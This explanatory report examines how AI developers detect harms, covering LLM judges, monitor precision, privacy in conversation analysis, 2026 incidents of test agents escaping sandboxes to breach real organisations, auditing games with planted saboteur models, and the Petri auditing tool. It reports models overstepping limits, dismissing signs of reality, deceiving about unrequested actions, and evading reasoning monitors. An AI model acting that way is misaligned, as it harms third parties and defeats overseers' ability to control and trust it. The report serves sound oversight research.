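The judges had to find these differences in the conversations without being told what they were, so the check is good evidence that the method finds real problems. Like Rowe and colleagues' comparison with the experts' list, it is weaker evidence that the method can find them first. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish a dated example of a problem that the judges found before users or journalists described it, and Sheahan's examples have no dates.

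The second check compared the judges with human experts. OpenAI assembled a test set from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the experts rated the seriousness of the problems. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which did better than the still older o1. The stronger judges gave severity ratings closer to the experts' and had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Most of the gain came from finding more of the real problems. Letting a judge reason for longer helped less than using a stronger model.

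Sheahan expects the search to keep improving as models do. That seems likely for mistakes a more capable model can recognise, such as out-of-date information about an earthquake, but less certain for faults a judge shares with the model it judges. If both were trained to treat excessive praise as kindness, the judge may approve of it however capable it is.

### Why most alarms about a rare harm are false

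The test set contained a much higher share of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does. This makes testing practical but overstates the precision to expect in use, because precision depends on how common the harm is.

Suppose that a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations. A monitor finds 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations:

real cases flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

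harmless conversations flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

precision = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of all conversations correctly. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need about 336 hours to find the 90 cases.

| Harm occurs in | False-alarm rate | Real alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million | Precision |
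|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1% | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The third row uses the rate at which Anthropic found violations of its election rules in 2026. The error rates in every row are invented. New harms are usually rare at first, so a monitor's alarms are least reliable when an early warning would be most valuable.

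The last row shows that reducing false alarms helps far more than raising recall. Perfect recall in the second row would add only 10 real alarms and leave precision at 1%. A second model could reduce false alarms by checking the first model's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, some of the same conversations would probably mislead both models.

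Clustering the alarms could also help, since ninety cases of the same harm might form a recognisable group, while random mistakes would be scattered across many subjects. But mistakes often cluster too, as did the CVs and Dungeons & Dragons conversations that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged. A reviewer would still have to read examples before deciding that a cluster was a new harm.

### Privacy

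People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' business. A spam classifier can ignore nearly all of this, but an open-ended search has to process everything because nobody knows in advance what will matter. Platformer points out that a company could also use the same software to analyse customers for advertising or persuasion, with fewer protections than Anthropic uses.

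Anthropic's main reply is that the research version shows staff only general patterns. Claude leaves private details out of its summaries, a minimum cluster size removes small groups, and a final check deletes any description that is too specific. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The model that checked for private information had been 98% accurate on a separate test. Anthropic tells users that its employees have no access to raw conversations for this kind of analysis.

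These protections have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that such layered protections can still leak private facts, in tests on a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring further safeguards. For its 2026 pilot, it also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an adversary to settle the question.

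The Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster "substantially" for future studies. The change will protect users better, but outside researchers will see even fewer rare harms.

The assurance about raw conversations does not cover safety work, where a small number of authorised staff can read flagged conversations and identify accounts. Anthropic defends this practice by pointing to limited access and human judgement. It says it does not punish users automatically on the basis of a cluster, and that it published its methods so people would know the system existed. Users still have to trust the company to keep to these limits.

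Some users can keep their conversations out of certain analyses. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), consumers choose whether the company may use their chats to improve its models and its safeguards against abuse. OpenAI's search for worsening moods likewise leaves out people who have not allowed such use. These users may discuss the most sensitive matters, so these analyses could under-represent harms that mainly affect them.

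### What outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers see even less than the developer. In Anthropic's pilot, they received cluster descriptions and counts but not the conversations, so they could not check whether a surprising cluster was real. Anthropic also altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study, mostly because they described how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic has good reason to keep these methods secret, but a new kind of misuse might first appear among them.

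None of the three studies covered business customers or the API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Many specialised chatbots are built this way, and the invented meal planner probably would be too. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety purposes but does not publish the results.

Even the developer cannot see some business traffic. Customers with "zero data retention" agreements do not let Anthropic keep their conversations, and Anthropic excluded some of these customers from its Clio runs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that such agreements have become risky as models have grown more capable. For example, criminals have stolen customers' login details to misuse Claude, which is hard to notice without monitoring for unusual activity. The paper describes a new arrangement in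 which the data needed for monitoring will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Its stated purpose is to detect misuse and misbehaving agents, so it may do little to reveal other harms to a customer's own users.

Each developer sees only how its own models are used, so someone who spreads a fraud across several companies' chatbots may look harmless to all of them. Developers can also rarely tell from a conversation what happened afterward, such as whether anyone took a dangerous dose mentioned in it.

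When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer does not receive their conversations. Anyone who expects to be banned from a monitored service has a reason to switch to such a model. If they switch, the monitored service's figures will show less misuse, but the harm will continue, and only the victims or the people they turn to for help are likely to notice it.

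## Searching stored logs after a first incident: AI agents in real systems, 2026

Developers have their fullest records for the tests they run themselves, because they set the task and can store every step the model takes. In 2026 Anthropic's test records contained evidence of several break-ins at real organisations that its staff had not noticed for months. The company found them by retrospective log search, which means searching stored records for a harm after learning that it can happen. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 prompted the search.

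### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to earlier that week. The company's security software collects signals from across its systems, and a language model separates likely attacks from noise. Several signals that fitted together revealed the intrusion. This was closer to an open-ended search than a targeted one, because the software was looking for any unusual activity, not specifically for AI agents.

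Staff then used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. They concluded that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but did not know which model it used. They suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without safeguards. Both explanations implied a hostile attacker, and neither was correct.

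OpenAI had earlier warnings but took longer to understand them. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI lists three occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a software repository as a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
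- On 5 July, a second alert followed an outage. Responders found that agents had taken control of the repository as administrators, so they shut it down and blocked the routes the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents reached the internet by another route the next day and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Staff had read these alerts and understood much of what they meant, but they seem to have treated each one as a separate security problem. The leaders of incident detection and response did not realise that the messages between agents were important. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

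The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July and was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

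Until then, Hugging Face did not know whose AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not whom they had attacked. Neither company's records were enough to identify the harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) had already cited a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. The announcement helped OpenAI staff identify the breach within a day, though the company's own alert might have led them to the stolen credentials anyway.

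OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, although California officials later decided that the state's reporting law did not cover the breach. The disclosure counts as recognition because it was specific enough to guide a search for more cases. Anthropic began such a search two days later.

### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Staff looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

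Anthropic began searching the stored logs on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

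The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. Four of the six attacked the same organisation. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the activity.

In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about the incident and apparently without anyone learning that the package came from an AI test.

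### What the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had a large volume of transcripts, so it relied on an AI agent for the first search. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR, which was to review the incidents independently. When they searched these transcripts, they found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into real systems in January 2026.

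The first search had therefore failed in choosing which records to examine, so reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have helped. The discovery also moved the earliest known case back by about three months, which lengthened the detection lag for everyone involved.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software first selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

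Finding all four again is encouraging but is a weak test of recall. If a search found each case with a probability of only 47%, it would still find all four about 5% of the time:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

The people who designed the search also knew about these four cases, which may have made them easier to find than any that remained.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. For example, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

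The best-documented case is the false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

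For more than two months, both Anthropic and the police site held a record of the event that nobody had recognised. The police called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's staff were unaware of the tip for most of that time.

Even a reviewer who checked this run against its instructions could have passed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data or making purchases, but not from submitting forms.

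Other organisations reported cases too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September. These confirmations came after OpenAI's disclosure, so they added cases to a kind of harm that was already known.

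### How long each discovery took

The table covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Where Anthropic gives only a month, the lag is a range.

| Incident | Occurred | Found | Finder | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face, through anomaly detection | 5 days at most |
| The same breach, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with information from Hugging Face | 9 days |
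| Anthropic's first three incidents | Earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic, through a log search | 85–114 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic, after gathering files for METR | 182–242 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Anthropic | About 10 weeks |

The first two lags are measured from 11 July, when OpenAI says the agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Forlini's timeline, which draws on Hugging Face's later report, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, which would make both lags two days longer.

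These lags are for individual incidents. We can also measure the lag for the whole category of harm, in which AI models under test break into real organisations. The earliest known case was in January, and OpenAI publicly described the pattern on 21 July, so the detection lag was between 171 and 201 days. It could grow again if anyone finds an older case.

### Why nobody had read the evidence

Anthropic had focused its monitoring on how its own staff used AI agents, and it admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those built by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it used software to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

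Sampling works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. Seven runs were involved in the four incidents. If reviewers examine a random share s of all runs, the chance that they see at least one of the seven is:

1 − (1 − s)⁷

The chance of seeing such a run is about 7% with a share of 1%, and about 52% with a share of 10%. These shares are invented, and a reviewer who saw the run would still have to recognise it as a real break-in.

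That would have been difficult, because a transcript of a hacking test is supposed to describe a break-in. Each task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and both Anthropic and Irregular believed this. A reviewer who shared that belief could easily have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise. The transcripts were also long, since each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

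In the PyPI incident, Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the PyPI case because Claude's reasoning led it to treat the events as simulated. The monitors that Anthropic now uses to block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

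Once OpenAI had described the pattern, Anthropic's staff could check whether a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet, rather than judge whether each break-in looked suspicious. Software can help with this check by looking for real web addresses. This is why they could search 141,006 runs in about a day.

Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, largely because Claude had written that it believed its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after experiments in which it changed the evidence shown to the models. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

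### Failure of detection or success of tracking

Anthropic can reasonably call its search a success. It began searching within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, identified three incidents a day later and notified those affected the following Monday. Public incident databases can take years to add a case. Anthropic also searched without waiting for a complaint, and published a fourth incident that showed its first search had been incomplete.

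But the speed of the search is also the best evidence of a failure to search sooner. If staff could find the incidents in a day in July, they could have found the January one in February had they thought to look. They did not need to foresee a new mechanism, because AI companies already seal their test environments in case a model acts outside them, and Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in reports on earlier models. Harms that specialists foresee but nobody monitors, as happened here, should be the easiest to detect.

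The discovery also depended on circumstances outside Anthropic's control. OpenAI's agents happened to attack a company that noticed and announced the breach, and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. At least two of the organisations that Claude had entered noticed nothing. If OpenAI's agents had attacked one of them instead, Anthropic might have had no reason to search in July.

The false police tip is further evidence for the less favourable reading. It happened five days before Anthropic began its first search, and the company found it only after finishing a second search of 481 million transcripts. Staff were looking for break-ins in those searches, whereas the tip was submitted through a form on a public website. Anthropic therefore quickly tracked the harm that OpenAI had described but took about ten weeks to notice a related one, even though it was paying unusually close attention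 to its models' behaviour at the time.

Anthropic's first new safeguard had a similar limit. In August it introduced a classifier that stops a test when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. This should catch a repeat of the four break-ins, but it could miss a case like the police tip, where the model was supposed to be using the internet. After finding that case and others like it, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

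## Evaluations and audits before and after release

The hacking tests in which Claude broke into real organisations were evaluations, meaning planned tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers and outside groups evaluate models before release to decide whether they are safe enough, and afterwards to compare them or look for faults. An evaluation does not require anyone to have been harmed, so it could reveal a harm before it first occurs, if someone thinks to test for it.

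### How a harm becomes a test

Most evaluations are targeted searches. The evaluator names a harm, writes tasks that might bring it out, scores the system's outputs and sets a threshold for an acceptable result. For example, the mental health company Spring Health released VERA-MH, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). According to MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026), it scores how well a chatbot detects suicide risk, asks follow-up questions and guides the user to human care. Developers can use such scores to track whether a chatbot is improving. But a chatbot could score well and still harm the same user in other ways, such as by giving ruinous financial advice.

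Determining whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can be the hardest part of an evaluation, even when the developer has foreseen the danger and written tests for it. Anthropic foresaw that its models might become able to automate AI research and tests for this ability, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

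Evaluators often take their list of harms from past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) automates part of this work by comparing a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents and picking the most relevant. A language model then describes how similar failures might arise. An AI judge preferred the software's choices to those of a simpler system in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% for products from a later period. The software therefore handles new products, but Tang and colleagues did not check whether those products went on to fail in the ways it suggested. It also can't recommend an incident that has no precedent. After feedback from 21 users revealed gaps in how the software compared cases, the team added 13 features to the comparison, such as existing safeguards and the vulnerable groups affected.

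### Why a pass says nothing about other harms

Suppose that the maker of the invented meal planner tests it on 1,000 requests from people with nut allergies and finds no dangerous menus. If p is the true rate of dangerous menus for such requests, the chance of this clean result is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance is below 5% if p is more than about 0.3%, so the maker can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, provided the test requests resemble real ones. With a million such requests a month, even a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 dangerous menus, so a system that passes could also cause many cases of the harm that the maker did test for.

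The maker has run no tests on people with kidney disease, for whom the planner's salt substitute is dangerous. For them, the chance of finding no dangerous menus is:

(1 − p)⁰ = 1

The result will be clean whatever the value of p, so it provides no evidence about p. The nut allergy test might offer some indirect reassurance if both dangers had the same cause, such as a failure to ask about users' health. But the maker would need other evidence of the shared cause, because the score doesn't show why the planner passed.

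Developers can overlook even a familiar fault, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

### Model tests and real failures involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues from real incidents that model tests are aimed at the wrong place. Researchers recorded the failure most directly involved in each of the paper's 1,331 incidents.

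| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest single cause of incidents was the use of a system in a setting where it broke social expectations, such as those about what suits a child's age. This accounted for 398 incidents, twice as many as all model faults combined. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* concludes that model evaluations are necessary but cannot by themselves anticipate the harms that people most often report for children.

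The study ran no benchmarks, so it does not show that the systems involved had passed any. Its counts also depend on difficult judgements. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and on a sample of 150 their agreement about the main failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. The researchers call these findings provisional.

More importantly, tests could find more than the incidents coded as model faults. In 2023 Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers coded this as a failure of deployment, but according to the headline of the Washington Post article they cite, tests revealed the problem. An evaluator posing as a 13-year-old could have found it before release. In some of the 779 incidents, therefore, developers tested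 for the wrong users, which is easier to correct than a harm that no test can detect.

The study also found gaps in the lists that evaluators might use to choose their tests. The researchers began with categories of harm written mainly for adults, but some cases in an early round of coding did not fit, so they added types such as compulsive use, dependency and the sexualisation of children. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 incidents.

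### Auditing games

In an audit, investigators can look for anything worrying in a model, rather than running a fixed set of tasks as in a benchmark. If they find nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or they missed something. To address this problem, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would score well with the software that grades answers during training, even where the software was wrong. Three teams discovered it, using methods that included searching the training data and analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth team had no access to the training data or the model's internals, and failed. Four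 teams are too few to measure how much access matters, but the result suggests that outside auditors, who often have to work without either, could miss hidden objectives.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used a similar game to test Anthropic's pre-release audit of its models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

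He judged all five models correctly. He put the chance of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Someone guessing at random would get all five right only 1 time in 32, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But two harmless models are too few to show how often the audit would raise a false alarm.

The automated auditor on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it combined them into an overall report and average scores. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 conversations contain blatant sabotage and score 1, while the rest average 0.3 because the model is generally erratic:

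(20 × 1 + 1,980 × 0.3) / 2,000 = 0.307

The average barely differs from the 0.3 of an erratic but harmless model. Bowman succeeded because he read the conversations with the highest scores. A score for bizarre, unprompted behaviour was especially useful, although it did not describe sabotage. A broad score like this is a good way to notice a harm that nobody has named yet, provided that someone reads the conversations it flags.

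The game was less open-ended than an audit for unknown harms, because Bowman knew that he was looking for sabotage. It also showed that detection depends heavily on testing a model in the right setting. On most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, subtle flaws were no more common in the saboteurs' work than in the harmless models' work, and general tests of ability found no significant differences. An evaluator who used only those tests would have passed all five models. The audit succeeded but missed a simple way to expose one saboteur. When researchers gave that model the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it completed the sentence with a plan to insert security flaws at Anthropic.

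### Automated auditors

The auditor in this game was an internal version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. Anthropic argues that AI models can behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand. Petri works as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to explore.
2. An AI auditor acts it out with the model under test. According to *Petri*, a summary of the tool, the auditor can send messages, change the model's standing instructions, invent tools for it to use and rewind the conversation to try something else.
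3. Another AI model, the judge, scores the conversation on a list of behaviours, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.
4. Researchers read the conversations that look most worrying.

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that in a first trial on 14 models, Petri found deception and whistleblowing. Researchers already knew of both behaviours, so Petri's contribution was to find them quickly in many models.

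Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger comparison. Two auditors each ran 181 seed instructions on every model, producing 362 conversations per model, and three judges scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. When researchers read its conversations, they noticed that it would do something nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. Petri scored unrequested actions and deception separately, so the scores alone did not show this connection.

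People can also find harms in a test meant to measure something else. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model's unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A score that recorded only whether the model completed the hacking task would not have revealed these effects.

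### How far the results depend on the people who write the tests

Petri is partly targeted and partly open-ended. Its auditor can improvise and the model can respond in unexpected ways, but a person chooses each starting point. If none of the 181 seed instructions involves medical advice, for example, Petri is unlikely to find a new fault in how a model gives it. Anthropic also warns that the absolute values of the scores mean little, because they depend on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour.

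Anthropic's researchers get ideas for instructions from brainstorming, safety research and real incidents, and they deliberately consider situations that seem implausible today. An instruction based on a real incident can only help find repeats of that incident. The researchers suggest discarding drafts that seem unlikely to produce useful results and trying the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. This advice may also favour known problems, because a draft about a fault that only future models will have could look like a failure at this stage.

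Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute seed instructions, which could widen the search considerably, because a teacher or a debt adviser would think of scenarios that AI researchers would miss. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred control of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026. Anthropic hopes that this will make the results more credible. It has also joined Petri to another of its tools, Bloom, which examines chosen behaviours in more depth. This should improve tracking rather than detection, since someone has to choose the behaviours first.

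A low score can mislead even when the instructions cover the right harm. Anthropic rewrote some scenarios to make opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that some models had probably missed or ignored the opportunities. Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

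### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Developers can measure how often auditors succeed by planting flaws for them to find, and could test live monitoring the same way. But the results apply to real flaws only if the planted ones resemble them, and Treutlein and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they do. They trained their three saboteur models on examples from a model that they had told to sabotage Anthropic, and did not train them to hide the sabotage. All three sometimes sabotaged work so blatantly that no one could mistake it for an error. A real saboteur might make code slightly worse in ways that look like ordinary mistakes, or behave well whenever it detected signs of an audit.

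The game was harder than a real audit in one respect. The harmless models were more erratic than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells, so it was harder to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models. If the harmless models had behaved as well as the versions Anthropic sells, the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs without help.

The tools can also share the flaw they are meant to find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. The researchers built oracles from small models with a planted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle consistently under-detected its own fixation but could detect the other. This result may not hold for dangerous flaws in large models. Still, it is a reason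 to build auditing tools from a different model where possible, because a company that uses its own models to audit their successors may pass on a blind spot.

The 2026 break-ins differed from these planted flaws because Claude was recklessly pursuing its assigned task, not a secret goal. Mitchell reports that Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which would include Claude Opus 4.6. That assessment did not lead staff to the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

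### METR's judgement of Anthropic's methods

Anthropic periodically assesses the risks from its models by combining evidence from its tests, audits and monitoring. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive flaw that the company does not know about. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models and its audits of them. It acknowledges that some flaws appear only in certain contexts and may be harder to find than it expects.

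Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

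The doubt about detection matters more here than the agreement about the level of risk. If Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" even when the risk was high, the rating is not evidence that the risk is low. The remaining reassurance comes from the models' limited abilities. It will weaken as models improve, and saturated tests make those abilities harder to measure.

At least one of Anthropic's earlier ratings had been too favourable. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company revised its past assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a classifier gap that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months.

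Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during publication. For its later review of research automation, METR had much wider access to unpublished data.

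Outside reviewers also rely on other channels to report incidents. In an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. At the time, nobody knew about the January break-in. It had happened during a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that the existing channels would have reported them.

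### Harms that no test of a model alone can show

Some harms depend on how people respond to a model's output. In 2025, software at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A test could measure how often the software makes such mistakes, but not what the school and the police would do next. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

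Other harms build up over months. A 14-year-old formed a close relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions, and died by suicide in 2024. The study notes that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule, so a test that scores replies one at a time would miss it. It recommends evaluating whole sessions. Automated auditors could help by holding very long conversations, but tests with a simulated teenager would not show whether a real one loses sleep or drifts away from friends.

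A harm can also come from many uses that are each acceptable. In the spam network that Anthropic found with Clio, no single conversation broke its rules. Similarly, suppose that a lending model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants, and that regulators consider this tolerable because people can apply elsewhere. If three lenders use different models that make their mistakes independently, the share of good applicants whom all three reject is:

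0.05³ = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000

If all three lenders buy the same model and use the same information, the share is 5%. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so no test of the model would reveal the difference. Someone would have to know which lenders use it, or notice that all three were rejecting the same people.

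## Whistleblowers and internal reporting

If three lenders buy the same faulty model, someone in the vendor's sales department probably knows it. Employees learn such things through ordinary work, without looking for harm. Staff at AI companies can also see unreleased models, internal security alerts, unpublished test results and the arguments that precede a launch. Some of what they notice never shows up in a measurement. For example, some OpenAI staff felt uneasy about an April 2025 ChatGPT update before its release.

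People with access to the records of an incident may not notice it. Anthropic held the records of Claude's January 2026 break-in for months before its staff knew what was in them.

An employee who notices a problem usually tells a colleague or manager first. If that fails, the employee can use a formal internal channel, write to senior leaders or the board, and eventually go to a regulator or the press. A report of a new harm can easily get lost at the first step because the manager has no procedure for it. This seems to have happened to OpenAI's early warnings about its agents in 2026.

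A memo would count as recognition inside the company if it described a pattern clearly enough for others to look for more cases. Outsiders learn nothing from it until the company acts or someone passes it on, so even an early internal report may give the public no warning.

### Who may report what

California's SB 53, which also requires companies to report incidents, added a whistleblower section to the state's Labor Code. The section bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. The section covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list journalists.

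Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. Other employees can rely on California's older whistleblower law, but only if they report a violation of law. Neither law covers contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to SB 53.

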